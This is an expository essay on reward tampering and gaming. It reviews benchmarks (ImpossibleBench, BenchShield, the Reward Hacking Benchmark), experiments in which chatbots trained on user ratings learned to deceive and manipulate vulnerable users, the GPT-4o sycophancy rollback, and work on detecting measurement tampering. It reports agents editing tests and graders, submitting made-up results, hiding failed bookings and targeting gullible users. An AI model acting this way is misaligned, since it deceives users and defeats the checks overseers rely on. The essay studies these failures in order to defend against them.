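Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent entirely on previously recorded experience, which the agent's actions can't change. Kumar and colleagues therefore treat it as one way to secure the feedback mechanism, though they say only that it may leave opportunities to tamper "absent or severely limited".

That caution seems right, because an earlier agent may have shifted its own ratings while it was collecting the data. A new agent trained on those records will learn that whatever came before the inflated ratings was good behaviour, so it can learn to tamper without having interacted with the feedback mechanism itself.

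Kumar and colleagues also expect few real deployments to be purely offline. They expect designers to alternate between collecting data, training the agent and deploying it, which gives the agent a way to reach its feedback.

1. A company trains the assistant on ratings that users once gave to human assistants.
2. The assistant goes to work. Some of its messages flatter the users, who respond with higher ratings.
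3. The company adds the new ratings to its records and trains the assistant again.
4. Training reinforces the flattery, and the updated assistant flatters users more in the next round.

The data are fixed within each round of training, but the assistant helps to shape the data for later rounds. Its tampering takes longer to affect what it learns than it would for an agent that learns continuously. The delay gives the company a chance to remove suspect ratings before training on them, but it has to recognise them first, which is hard when a user sincerely reports a 9.

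Even a model that has finished training may receive feedback during a task. A coding agent typically runs the tests, reads which ones failed and tries again. Zhong and colleagues gave agents contradictory tests that they could pass only by cheating, and reported the failures after each submission. Allowing up to ten submissions instead of one raised the average cheating rate on one set of software-repair tasks from 33% to 38%. It also raised the share of correct solutions on the unaltered versions of the tasks from 80% to 83%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that models become more inclined to cheat after honest attempts fail. The cheating rate could also have risen because it counts only cheats that worked, and ten submissions give a model more chances to get one to work. The rate also combines tampering with gaming.

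Memory can have some of the same effect as training. Roth and colleagues had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row and let them remember the earlier games. The models often played several games before first opening the answer file, but once a model had opened it, it almost always did so again.

### Isolation as a security problem

The clearest way to stop an agent from tampering is to keep it away from the feedback mechanism. Kumar and colleagues compare this to computer security. Robotics laboratories, for example, often keep the robot in a different place from the machines that calculate its rewards. With such careful design, the secure feedback assumption may hold.

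Isolation is harder when the feedback depends on a large system that nobody can easily check. Kumar and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a trading firm and receives the firm's net profit as its reward. Many of the firm's assets are difficult to value, and the AI finds subtle changes to the profit calculation that inflate the result. The owners could expose the error by regularly selling everything for cash, but that would be expensive, so the firm loses a lot of money before anyone notices.

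Coding agents often work in a folder that also contains their tests, and the program that scores them reads files they wrote. In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) examined which weaknesses agents had exploited in such settings. They started from more than 31,000 public runs on the benchmarks Terminal-Bench 3, SkillsBench and ClawsBench. They fixed the version of each task, required complete records of what the agent did and how it was scored, and had three annotators review every record independently. Of the 456 runs in the resulting collection, 314 contained reward hacking.

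That is 69% of the collection, but it isn't an estimate of how often agents hack. Zheng and colleagues don't describe any random sampling, and the collection mixes exploits that occurred naturally with ones that were elicited deliberately. The 314 trajectories are only about 1% of the runs in the original pool, and they include failed attempts.

Not all 314 hacking trajectories involved tampering. Zheng and colleagues classified each exploit by the boundary that the agent crossed. On Terminal-Bench 3, which supplied 252 of the trajectories, most exploits were of two types. In one, the agent took control of files or settings that belong to the evaluation, which is tampering. In the other, it satisfied the checks without doing the intended work, which is mostly gaming. On ClawsBench, nearly all the exploits consisted of looking at protected information, which doesn't by itself alter the agent's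 feedback. The SkillsBench exploits were split between looking at protected information and satisfying inadequate checks.

The annotators also recorded what made each exploit possible. Among the conditions they could classify, the most common was that the agent could write to something that determined the score, followed by exposed answers or other protected information, and then weak checks on the final result. These conditions all existed before the agent began, but agents typically did legitimate work before trying to exploit them. The median first attempt came 60% of the way through a run, and the median first success came 76% of the way through. Inspecting the workspace at the start could have revealed the weakness, but watching only the first few actions would usually have missed the exploit.

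A weakness in a task doesn't show that any particular agent exploited it. In one task, agents had to work out which billing records belonged to the same customer. In one run, the agent built a method for matching the records it had been given. In another, the agent found a public copy of the answers and submitted those. Both runs earned full marks, and the task was equally vulnerable in each.

### Hiding the tests and hardening the workspace

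*ImpossibleBench* gives some idea of how often agents cheat when they can access the tests. Zhong and colleagues either added a test that contradicted an existing one, as in the results already described, or changed the expected result of one test. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the software-repair tasks when one expected result was changed, compared with 54% when the tests contradicted each other. Both figures leave out failed attempts to cheat, because Zhong and colleagues counted a cheat only if the agent passed the tests.

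On shorter problems that asked for a single function, GPT-5 cheated in only 2.9% of cases with one changed result, compared with 76% on the repair tasks. The greater complexity of the repair tasks could explain the gap, but agents also had tools for working with many files on those tasks and no tools on the short problems. Part of the gap may therefore come from the wider range of actions available to the agents.

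Hiding the tests brought the success rate of cheating close to zero. It prevents both tampering, where an agent edits the tests, and one common kind of gaming, where it tailors its code to them. However, hiding the tests also made agents solve fewer of the original, unaltered tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided most of that decline and prevented edits, but left other ways to cheat, as the earlier results showed.

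The read-only condition also shows why attempts and successes need separate counts. Zhong and colleagues restored the original test files before scoring, so an agent that edited a test anyway gained nothing and wasn't counted as cheating. The lower rate therefore shows that fewer cheats worked, but not how many agents tried to cheat.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured hacking on tasks that agents could solve honestly. Thaman tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on cleaning data, searching logs, speeding up programs and rebuilding datasets from fragments. In the basic workspace, agents could reach grading scripts and files containing information about the task. Thaman says this matches common practice in public benchmarks and that he added no further weaknesses. He then tried four protective measures, separately and together.

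| Change to the workspace | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Randomise file names, or require a random code in intermediate files | 5.2% |
| Check each step by recomputing it or requiring proof that it ran | 4.4% |
| Remove files that could reveal answers or grading details | 4.1% |
| Grade outside the agent's environment, protect the grading files and reject malformed output | 3.8% |
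| All four measures | 0.8% |

Agents completed 83.2% of the tasks without the measures and 82.8% with all four, a difference that isn't statistically significant. So better security barely reduced honest performance, unlike hiding the tests in *ImpossibleBench*. Thaman doesn't explain why the starting figure is 6.5% when a plain average of the rates he gives for the 13 models is about 4.6%. The large proportional fall is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

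These rates cover six kinds of exploit, and tampering with the evaluation's code or settings made up 19% of all exploits. The most common, at 31%, was skipping required work, for example by inventing intermediate results. In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that checked its submission, found that it never opened the required trained model, and submitted made-up scores with an empty model file. This was gaming rather than tampering, because the script ran as written. Thaman doesn't say how much of the reduction from 6.5% to 0.8% came from less tampering.

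His figures include failed attempts at tampering. They count agents that wrote to a protected file, even if the grader ignored the change, and agents that tried to crash the grader, even though a crash earned nothing. This makes the fall harder to explain by more attempts failing. The agents probably found fewer ways to try tampering when the grading files were out of sight.

Hiding part of the evaluation can also make exploits more common. Thaman linked some tasks into chains of up to seven steps, each of which depended on earlier results. Exploits became much more common when a chain reached its fifth step, the first at which the grader used data or limits that the agent couldn't check. Thaman attributes this to agents taking more shortcuts when they can no longer verify their own work. The chains were also getting longer, but the jump came at the fifth step in all four task families.

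Zheng and colleagues estimated the effect of security measures by checking which recorded exploits each measure, used alone, would have made impossible. They estimate that running the verifier (the program that checks the result) in a separate environment would have protected between 82% and 95% of the vulnerable tasks, depending on whether the exploit involved reading protected information, controlling the evaluation's files, passing undeclared material to the verifier, or supplying the reward from a source the agent controls. Making task files read-only would have protected only a third of the tasks in which agents could control parts of the evaluation. Blocking network access would have helped with 2%.

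No measure would have helped where the verifier counted a crash as a pass, or where its checks didn't capture the intended task. The first flaw is especially relevant to tampering. In 21 of the recorded exploits, an agent gained control of something in the evaluation and then benefited because the evaluation counted a failure as a success.

These estimates assume that a blocked agent would have given up. Zheng and colleagues didn't rerun the agents under each measure, so they couldn't see whether agents would have found another route. Even a separate verifier has to accept the agent's work, and agents can exploit this. In one task, an agent had to prove a theorem in a language that checks proofs automatically. The verifier ran separately and rebuilt the project from scratch, but the agent's submission included a setting that switched off part of the proof checking, and the agent earned full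 marks for an invalid proof. This is better described as tampering than as gaming because the setting changed what the verifier did, even though the agent used only the permitted channel.

### Unclear permissions

An agent may be able to open a file without knowing whether it is allowed to. Roth and colleagues explained the rules of each game and listed the file commands in their prompts, but deliberately didn't specify which files the model was allowed to read or change. They argue that instructions in real deployments have the same gap, because nobody can list every permitted and forbidden action.

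One study tested 12 models on 21 games, usually in series of three, and planted four kinds of opportunity to cheat. On average, models exploited a bug in the game's code in 34.8% of the series that contained one. They read an opponent's private instructions in 17.5% and opened a file containing the answer in 12.7%. They edited a file whose text would reach the opponent in 3.8%. Seven models never did this, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did it in 31.4% of its series.

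None of this was tampering with the reward, which Roth and colleagues left unchanged. Writing to the opponent's file comes closest because it interferes with another player's information, but the game still scored the result by its usual rules. The rates include triggered opportunities whether or not they helped the model win. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a model might open a file out of curiosity or trigger a bug by accident. They think deliberate cheating is more likely because models often described the exploit in their reasoning and repeated it.

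A smaller experiment with five models compared ordinary prompts with prompts that told the model to follow the rules or explicitly banned hacking. Clearer instructions reduced hacking in every model but didn't eliminate it. Some of the hacking under ordinary prompts may therefore have occurred because the models misunderstood what was allowed, but that wouldn't explain the hacking that continued after an explicit ban.

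Instructions made an even larger difference in some of the experiments by Zhong and colleagues. All four of their prompts forbade changes to the tests. With the two loosest prompts, GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 each cheated on more than 85% of the short problems with contradictory tests. Under the strictest prompt, which included an instruction to stop and explain if a test conflicted with the specification, the rates fell to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. The loosest prompt also included an instruction to pass all the tests, so some of the cheating under it could be an attempt to obey. But the rates stayed above 85% with the second-loosest prompt, which left that instruction out.

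The software-repair tasks were less sensitive to wording. A looser prompt raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%. Letting agents report a faulty task to a human and stop had a larger effect. GPT-5's rate dropped from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The agents could reach the tests just as easily as before, but they used that access less often to pass by tampering or gaming.

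### Opportunity and incentive

Taking away an agent's access to its feedback mechanism removes an opportunity to tamper but not the incentive. If the test file is locked, an agent rewarded for passing tests would still earn that reward by editing them if it got around the lock.

Locking the feedback mechanism can still remove an agent's reason to tamper with it. In the earlier example, an attempt meant giving up ten steps of honest reward, so an agent that knew it would fail would do better to keep working. Training also can't reinforce edits for the reward they would bring if they never succeed. But this protection applies only to the routes the designer has closed, and only while they stay closed.

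Thaman's results weakly suggest that agents sometimes switch to a different exploit when one is made harder. If each of his four measures had reduced exploits by the same proportion in combination as it did alone, about 1.3% of runs would still have contained an exploit, but only 0.8% did. Switching would produce a gap in this direction, because each measure would look less effective alone if agents could turn to another exploit. The gap is small, though, and could be due to chance.

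Models with equal access can still produce exploits at different rates, which shows more directly that opportunity isn't the whole explanation. Thaman compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share an architecture and initial training. V3's later training relied mainly on imitating examples, while R1-Zero's consisted of reinforcement learning. On identical tasks, V3 produced exploits in 0.6% of runs (95% confidence interval 0.1–2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0–18.5%). The gap was similar in all four families of tasks.

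Access can't explain that difference. Reinforcement learning may explain it, but the models' later training also differed in other ways, and Thaman presents the result as an association. The rates also combine all six kinds of exploit, so they don't measure tampering alone. R1-Zero most often skipped required work, with tampering second, while V3's few exploits mainly used leaked information.

Making honest work harder also increased exploits, even though it opened no new route to them. Thaman's harder versions of the tasks had more data, tighter limits and additional checks, and successful honest runs needed a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. Every model exploited the harder versions more often. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3, and from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though that last increase wasn't statistically significant. This fits Wu and Tang's earlier finding that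 tampering came to dominate when correct solutions were scarce. But Thaman's models weren't learning during the test, and most of the exploits he counted weren't tampering.

Some agents attempt exploits even when they have no opportunity to succeed. Zheng and colleagues couldn't assign 43% of the enabling conditions in their collection to a category. In roughly half of those cases, the agent had acted on a feature of the workspace that the verifier didn't use. These attempts make up about a fifth of all the exploits they recorded, and a count of successful hacks would miss them. An agent's belief about what it can reach may therefore matter as much as what it can actually reach, because a restriction deters only agents that know about it.

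A sealed environment is therefore a poor place to find out whether an agent's design favours tampering, so REALab leaves the registers within the agent's reach. Kumar and colleagues would be extremely wary of using a design elsewhere if it tampered in REALab, but they caution that one that doesn't may still tamper in the real world, where there are more ways to do so and the agent often has to interact with its supervisors.

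## Tasks that require contact with the source of feedback

Tasks differ in their coupling, which is how much contact with the feedback mechanism they require. Isolation protects the feedback of many robots and coding agents, such as when a designer keeps a robot's reward computer in another building. But isolation would make a personal assistant's task impossible, because the assistant has to talk to the person who rates it.

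### Doing the task and tampering at once

Kumar and colleagues explain coupling by comparing policies that perform the task well with those that interfere with the feedback. If the two classes are clearly distinct during training, an agent can learn the task without learning to tamper, even though tampering is possible. If they overlap heavily, the agent may find it very hard to avoid even accidental tampering.

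Suppose a robot stacks crates while a supervisor watches and rates the result. Almost every good way of stacking crates leaves the supervisor's judgement alone, so the robot would have to do something odd to affect it. Now suppose two assistants arrange the same trip equally well. One describes the hotel accurately, while the other exaggerates a little and gets a better rating. Both do the task, but the second also tampers with its feedback. Training on the ratings favours the second assistant, although it does nothing that looks like an attack.

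An agent can also affect its feedback while doing exactly what the user wants. Kumar and colleagues give the example of an assistant that enlarges the text on a user's screen. If the user later fills in a satisfaction survey, the larger text may make some questions harder to notice, which would change the feedback.

Coupling depends on the kind of feedback as well as on the task. Inaccurate news may lead a supervisor to approve things they would otherwise reject, but it doesn't change their bank balance. An agent rewarded according to that balance therefore has less to gain from misleading the supervisor. But a bank balance omits most of what a person wants from an assistant, so using it as the reward makes tampering less likely and gaming more likely.

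### What the task teaches the agent

Kumar and colleagues give two reasons why coupling makes tampering more likely. One is that the agent learns from the task what it needs to know to tamper. A good assistant has to predict how its user will react to a suggestion, and it can use the same predictions to choose whatever will get a high rating. A crate-stacking robot, by contrast, learns about weight and balance, not about how to please its supervisor.

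An agent can also try out tampering in the course of ordinary work. An assistant that recommends political articles will recommend some polarising ones. If these make the user's tastes more predictable, and so easier to satisfy, the user's ratings will reinforce such recommendations. The assistant might also happen to persuade the user that the services it can easily automate are the most important, or that its critics aren't worth listening to.

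Agents are less likely to tamper with their feedback when they rarely have the opportunity, but tasks that require contact with the source of feedback largely remove this protection. If one reply in 50 happens to flatter the user, an assistant that writes 1,000 replies will try flattery about 20 times without searching for it.

REALab shows some of this effect, although its tasks are only loosely coupled to the registers. One agent tested there mostly gathered apples as intended, but it picked up a register when it was close enough to affect its feedback immediately, most often when collecting an apple had brought it right next to one. Kumar and colleagues consider the loose coupling a limitation that makes tampering less likely than in many real applications, and they suggest adding tasks that can't be done without moving the registers.

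How easily people can be influenced also matters. Kumar and colleagues cite research in which recommendation algorithms significantly changed how much people said they enjoyed films and jokes. The evidence on political polarisation is weaker, as most of the large experiments they review found fairly mild effects, in both directions.

### Training on ratings from users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments that trained chatbots on ratings from the users they talked to. A second language model simulated these users, writing both their messages and their ratings. Most of the experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely.

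1. The chatbot talks to simulated users, who rate its replies.
2. The researchers select the conversations with the best and the worst ratings.
3. They update the chatbot to make replies like the best ones more likely and replies like the worst ones less likely.
4. The updated chatbot starts the next round.

Williams and colleagues repeated this in four kinds of conversation until the ratings stopped rising. They call everything the chatbot learned "feedback gaming" and liken it to tampering, but the chatbot interfered with the user's judgement in only some of the four cases.

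| Conversation | What the chatbot learned | Tampering or gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk: the user wants to do something harmful | To encourage it, including violence, theft and drug use | Mostly gaming: the user rewards support for an existing desire |
| Political questions: the user's opinion shows in the question | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion | Mostly gaming: the user rewards agreement |
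| Booking: the booking tool fails, which the user can't see | To claim success, ignore the failure or talk the user out of booking | Tampering: the chatbot misleads the user before they rate it |
| Advice: the user hesitates over a harmful action | To play down the risks so that the user goes ahead | Tampering: the user's experience of the action raises later ratings |

In one advice conversation, a transplant patient asks whether they can safely skip a dose of the drug that stops their body from rejecting the organ. The trained chatbot tells them to trust their gut. The patient skips the dose and reports feeling free, and the chatbot congratulates them.

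Before training, the chatbot behaved well in nearly all conversations, apart from some in the advice setting. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. The training method relied on random variation between replies and had no special way of looking for manipulation. This fits the argument about exploration, because some ordinary replies are bound to be slightly more agreeable or less candid than others, and training can build on these differences.

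In the experiment's advice conversations, simulated users who took the harmful action had a good experience by design and could give higher ratings afterwards. The results therefore show that a model learns through training to find and exploit users who respond this way, but they don't show how many real people do.

### Singling out the users who can be influenced

Few people in a therapy-like conversation would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore ran further experiments in which only some of the simulated users rewarded harmful replies, while the rest rewarded sound advice. Before each conversation, the chatbot received notes on the user's history and character. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies, it learned to give them such replies and to behave properly with everyone else.

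In two test conversations, a chef named Mateo confesses in identical words to shouting at his assistant and snapping at his wife. When the notes describe him as independent, the chatbot praises his courage and offers to help him find the causes of his anger. When they describe him as gullible, it tells him that his staff and family are weak and that his wife should be more submissive.

Treating the two groups differently earns the highest observed ratings. A chatbot that encouraged everyone would lose approval from 98% of users, and one that encouraged nobody would miss the higher ratings from the other 2%. The notes are meant to help the chatbot adapt to each person, but here it could also use them to identify whom to exploit. This is the overlap between useful and dangerous knowledge that Kumar and colleagues describe. In follow-up experiments where half the users were open to influence,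 the chatbot could also learn to distinguish them by arbitrary traits, by subtle differences in their first message, or by their behaviour later in the conversation, though it made a few more mistakes in some of these settings.

The 2% result comes only from the therapy conversations, so it measures gaming of users' existing tastes more than it measures tampering. A chatbot could presumably learn in the same way to select people it can deceive, but the experiment didn't test that.

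Paid raters are harder to target individually than users, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. It can still learn tricks that work on raters in general. A company that replaces paid raters with its own users therefore couples the chatbot's task more closely to the source of its feedback, even if the task stays the same.

### Safeguards that failed

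Williams and colleagues first mixed standard safety examples into every round of training. This reduced the harmful behaviour very little, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the chatbot's results on public tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language, so a developer who relied on those tests might have thought the safeguard had worked. The tests were poor at detecting the harm even without the added safety examples. Training on user ratings often left the scores unchanged, and when only 2% of users in therapy conversations rewarded harm, the scores didn't differ from those of the original model.

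The researchers also used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. They tried four versions of this filter, which often helped, but none was clearly the best. In therapy conversations and political questions, the filter removed much of the problematic material, but the chatbot could still learn to be consistently harmful from the borderline conversations that remained.

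In the booking conversations, filtering made the tampering harder to see. The chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and learned to discourage the user from booking. One user wanted a pass for a film festival but worried about reading subtitles. After the booking tool failed, the chatbot agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. Users will eventually discover that a ticket they were promised doesn't exist, but they may never find out that anything went wrong if the chatbot talks them out of booking.

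### Which preferences count as the user's

Judging whether an assistant has corrupted a user's feedback requires knowing what the uncorrupted feedback would have been. As this baseline, Kumar and colleagues use an idealised form of the preferences the user had before any manipulation. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how much depends on the choice of baseline.

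One extension of the standard model of reinforcement learning adds the user's state of mind, $\theta$, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The assistant's action can change $\theta$ as well as the rest of the world. Each state of mind has its own reward function, $R_\theta$, so the same person can score the same event differently in different states of mind.

In the main example, an AI system can show a man called Bob material about conspiracy theories. Before he has seen any, Bob would score being shown it at −100. The first exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores each further exposure at 100. The best policy is never to show him the material if judged by his original preferences, but always to show it if judged by his new ones, so no policy is best by both.

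Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards that a designer could use. Six of them differ in whose judgement they count.

| Standard | Who judges each step | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | The user as they are at that step | Can reward changing the user into someone easier to please |
| Final preferences | The user as they are at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
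| Initial preferences | The user as they were at the start | Can hold people to views they would have outgrown |
| Natural preferences | The user as they would have become without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that |
| Idealised preferences | One version of the user, chosen as the right one | Someone has to choose it |
| Unanimity | Every version the user could become, each of which must do at least as well as without the AI | Often permits only doing nothing |

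Showing Bob the material is the best plan by his current preferences whenever the system plans more than two steps ahead, because the later gains outweigh the first loss. By his final preferences, it is the best plan even for a single step. According to Carroll and colleagues, recommender systems that learn from clicks implicitly use the user's current preferences. Chatbots are usually trained by having people compare finished answers, which is closer to using final preferences because the person judges after the answer has had its effect.

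Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result about current preferences. It covers a simple class of worlds in which a user has two possible states of mind and can't return to the first after leaving it. Suppose the user's long-run average satisfaction can be higher after the change than under any policy that avoids it. An assistant that maximises current satisfaction and plans far enough ahead then has an incentive to bring about the change. The loss from changing the user occurs once, while the gain recurs at every later step. An agent that gives up some honest reward in order to tamper permanently makes a similar trade.

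Judging an assistant by the user's initial preferences seems safer in that the assistant gains nothing by changing them. But if Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist, this standard would favour keeping him one and pulling him back whenever he began to doubt. It can also favour changing people in ways they will regret. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but will hate being one. An assistant that serves this ambition makes him a poet and keeps encouraging him while he is miserable.

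The mathematics doesn't determine which standard is right because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, the same numbers can also describe influence that seems welcome. If Bob dreads a statistics course but is always glad afterward that he took it, a teacher who persuades him to take it produces the same numbers as the system that made him a conspiracy theorist. This resembles the earlier result that an agent can't identify tampering from its rewards alone. With human feedback, even a complete record of what the person wanted at every moment may not be enough to identify it.

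Some cases are still clear. Someone who asks for a restaurant table wants a real one both before and after the conversation, and a false confirmation earns a good rating only while they don't know it is false. The transplant patient's case is harder. They were already torn about the drug, so the chatbot's advice didn't clearly go against their initial preferences, and it seems to fit their later ones. Calling the advice tampering means relying on what the patient would want if they understood the risk and thought clearly about it. That is reasonable here, but such a standard becomes easier to dispute the further it departs from anything the person has said.

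### Flattery in GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a real case of training on user ratings. On 25 April 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

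The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may have contributed to the sycophancy. It thought that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also found that the model's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory increased it broadly.

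Whether the flattery tampered with a user's judgement or exploited a taste they already had depends on whether they would have chosen a candid or a flattering answer before the conversation. If they would have chosen flattery, the thumbs-up accurately reflects an existing taste, and this is gaming because the mistake was to treat that taste as the goal. It is tampering if they would have chosen candour but pressed thumbs-up after reading the flattery, because the answer changed the judgement that was supposed to evaluate it.

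Gaming seems the better description of the training itself. As OpenAI describes its method, the model writes an answer, the reward signals rate it, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. No user has to read the new answer, so a signal built from earlier thumbs-up data could reward flattery because people had liked it in the past, without the model influencing anyone during training.

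The case that the model tampered with its feedback is stronger for the period after people started using it. An answer that fuels someone's anger may change what they want to hear next, and therefore how they rate the next answer. OpenAI said in its first statement, quoted in a thread on its forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. If OpenAI had kept the update and trained the next one on the resulting ratings, any such influence would have entered the training data.

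User feedback also affected the decision to release the model. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive results. It later called this the wrong decision. User approval had rewarded flattery during training, and OpenAI then treated further approval as evidence that the training had gone well. Thumbs ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use all record how people respond to an answer they have already read, so none of them can show whether the answer matched their existing preferences or changed them.

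### Measurements that are expensive to check

People are one kind of complicated system that can supply feedback. Kumar and colleagues expect tampering to be especially likely when feedback depends on a large system and nobody can easily tell whether that system is working as intended.

An AI economist, for example, might be rewarded according to statistics such as unemployment and gross domestic product (GDP). Managing an economy may well involve changing tax rules, reporting requirements and the work of public agencies, and some of these changes also affect the statistics. The AI might find a small change in accounting methods that raises measured GDP without making anyone more productive. Each change could have a respectable justification, and the reported figures would look good while the economy did badly.

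Their AI trading firm has a similar problem, because the AI that trades also writes and runs the firm's programs. Selling all the assets would expose false profits, but the cost limits how often the firm can do it. Suppose selling everything and buying it back costs 3% of the firm's value. Checking every month would cost about 31% of the firm's value in a year. A yearly check would cost only 3%, but the AI could learn from false profits for up to twelve months before anyone noticed them.

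In a more extreme example, an AI manages a whole company, including the automated tools the owners use to follow what is happening. Its task therefore gives it control of nearly everything the owners know about the company. Kumar and colleagues consider this the most worrying of their examples, but wrote in 2020 that it required systems very different from those of the time. All three examples are hypothetical, so they show how tampering could happen, but not how often it does.

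### Detecting tampered measurements

If a decisive check takes too many resources, a designer can take several less demanding measurements and look for signs that the agent has interfered with them. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents some early tests of this approach. It defines measurement tampering as manipulating several measurements of an outcome so that it appears to have happened when it hasn't.

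In one of their four datasets, short computer programs describe a vault that contains a diamond. After a robber and a protector each act on the vault, three measurements check how shiny its contents are, how hard they are, and whether the vault's printed description mentions a diamond. In one example, a rock of the same hardness has replaced the diamond and altered code reports the right shine and description, so all three measurements wrongly indicate that the diamond is still there.

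Another dataset resembles the trading firm example. In its stories, an AI has to reach a profit target, and an auditor checks the result by visiting the bank's website, phoning the bank and analysing the transactions. In some stories, the AI plans to deceive the auditor. One plan includes a forged bank website, a deceptive email and invented transaction records.

Each dataset has a trusted part, with simple examples whose measurements are always right, and an untrusted part, whose measurements may be wrong. The detector has access to all the measurements but not to the truth about the untrusted examples. Roger and colleagues scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random genuine success above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

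One of their methods uses failed tampering to find successful tampering. They first train a language model to predict the measurements. Next, they look for untrusted examples where the measurements disagree, perhaps because someone has faked the vault's shine but not its hardness. They train a simple classifier to recognise these examples from the model's internal activity, then apply it to examples where all the measurements are positive. They hope the model represents a complete deception in much the same way as a partial one.

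This method did better than simple baselines on the diamonds, the stories and a third dataset about edited texts. On the stories, it still scored far below a detector trained on the true answers, which was nearly perfect. On the fourth dataset, which contained programs and their tests, the simple baselines did better than the new methods. That dataset is really about gaming, since the tests are intact and a faulty program passes because they don't cover every case. Roger and colleagues consider it less realistic because it has no failed tampering that leaves strong evidence behind.

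These early experiments used models from 2023, and no AI tampered with anything in them. Some of the texts and programming problems came from existing collections, and the researchers built the mismatches between measurements and truth into the data themselves. The results therefore show how well a detector recognises tampering that someone has described, but not how often agents tamper or how well they would hide it from a detector they had learned to evade.

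Later work treats this as part of a wider problem, detecting when a model produces a normal-looking output in an abnormal way. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) also starts from a trusted set of examples on which the model behaves normally. It uses influence functions to estimate how far a new output depends on the same model parameters as the trusted examples, and flags the output if the overlap is small. In the vault, a model might predict positive measurements in every trusted example because the diamond is still there. The method should then flag a prediction that relies instead on the altered code, even though the measurements are the same. The method doesn't need several measurements that can contradict one another, but its trusted examples must cover the normal ways of succeeding, or it may flag a legitimate solution just because it is new.

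Kumar and colleagues point out that a detector used to penalise tampering has to recognise every form of it. If it misses one, the agent still has a reason to use that form. The booking chatbot, for example, moved from lying to discouragement. A reader of *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, a LessWrong forum post about the datasets, objected more fundamentally that for most important tasks nobody can construct measurements that are both robust and independent of one another.

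The objection is strongest when the feedback comes from a person. A trading firm can check with its bank, auditor and buyers, so an AI that wants to deceive the firm has to mislead all of them. An assistant's designer can collect a thumbs-up, a survey and an interview, but all three come from the same user. If the assistant has changed that user's mind, the three measurements will agree, and a detector will find no inconsistency.

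## How the learning rule changes the incentive

Agents with the same access to their feedback mechanism can tamper with it at very different rates, depending on what feedback they learn from or how they use it. Uesato and colleagues showed this in REALab by training several agents on the Unlock Door task, where all of them could reach the registers, the movable blocks that carry the feedback.

### The Unlock Door results

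The best strategy in Unlock Door is to collect all the small apples before going for the large one behind the door. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the value the agent read from the feedback register ever differed by more than 10 from the value written to it. The figures therefore measure tampering rather than gaming, but they include cases where the agent tampered by accident.

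One agent learned from true rewards that bypassed the registers, so it had nothing to gain by moving the blocks. It still tampered in 6% of episodes, which gives a baseline for accidental tampering.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
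| Decoupled approval, Q-learning without correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

A policy gradient method changes the probability of each action directly. Q-learning estimates a score for each action and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. With either method, replacing rewards with approval reduced tampering sharply, and decoupling reduced it further. The decoupled policy gradient agent tampered no more often than the agent that had nothing to gain from tampering.

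These are averages over two training runs, each tested on 5,000 episodes. For most agents, the tampering rate varied by less than 3% between runs. The standard agent's rate varied by 20% across three runs. Uesato and colleagues attribute this variation to the size of the agent's observed returns, which were roughly 300 times larger than those of the agent with secure rewards.

The approval scores came from a neural network that had already learned the task from true rewards. The standard agent had no such help, which may explain part of the gap between returns of 1.0 and 13.4. The comparison between ordinary and decoupled approval is better controlled, because both used scores from the same network.

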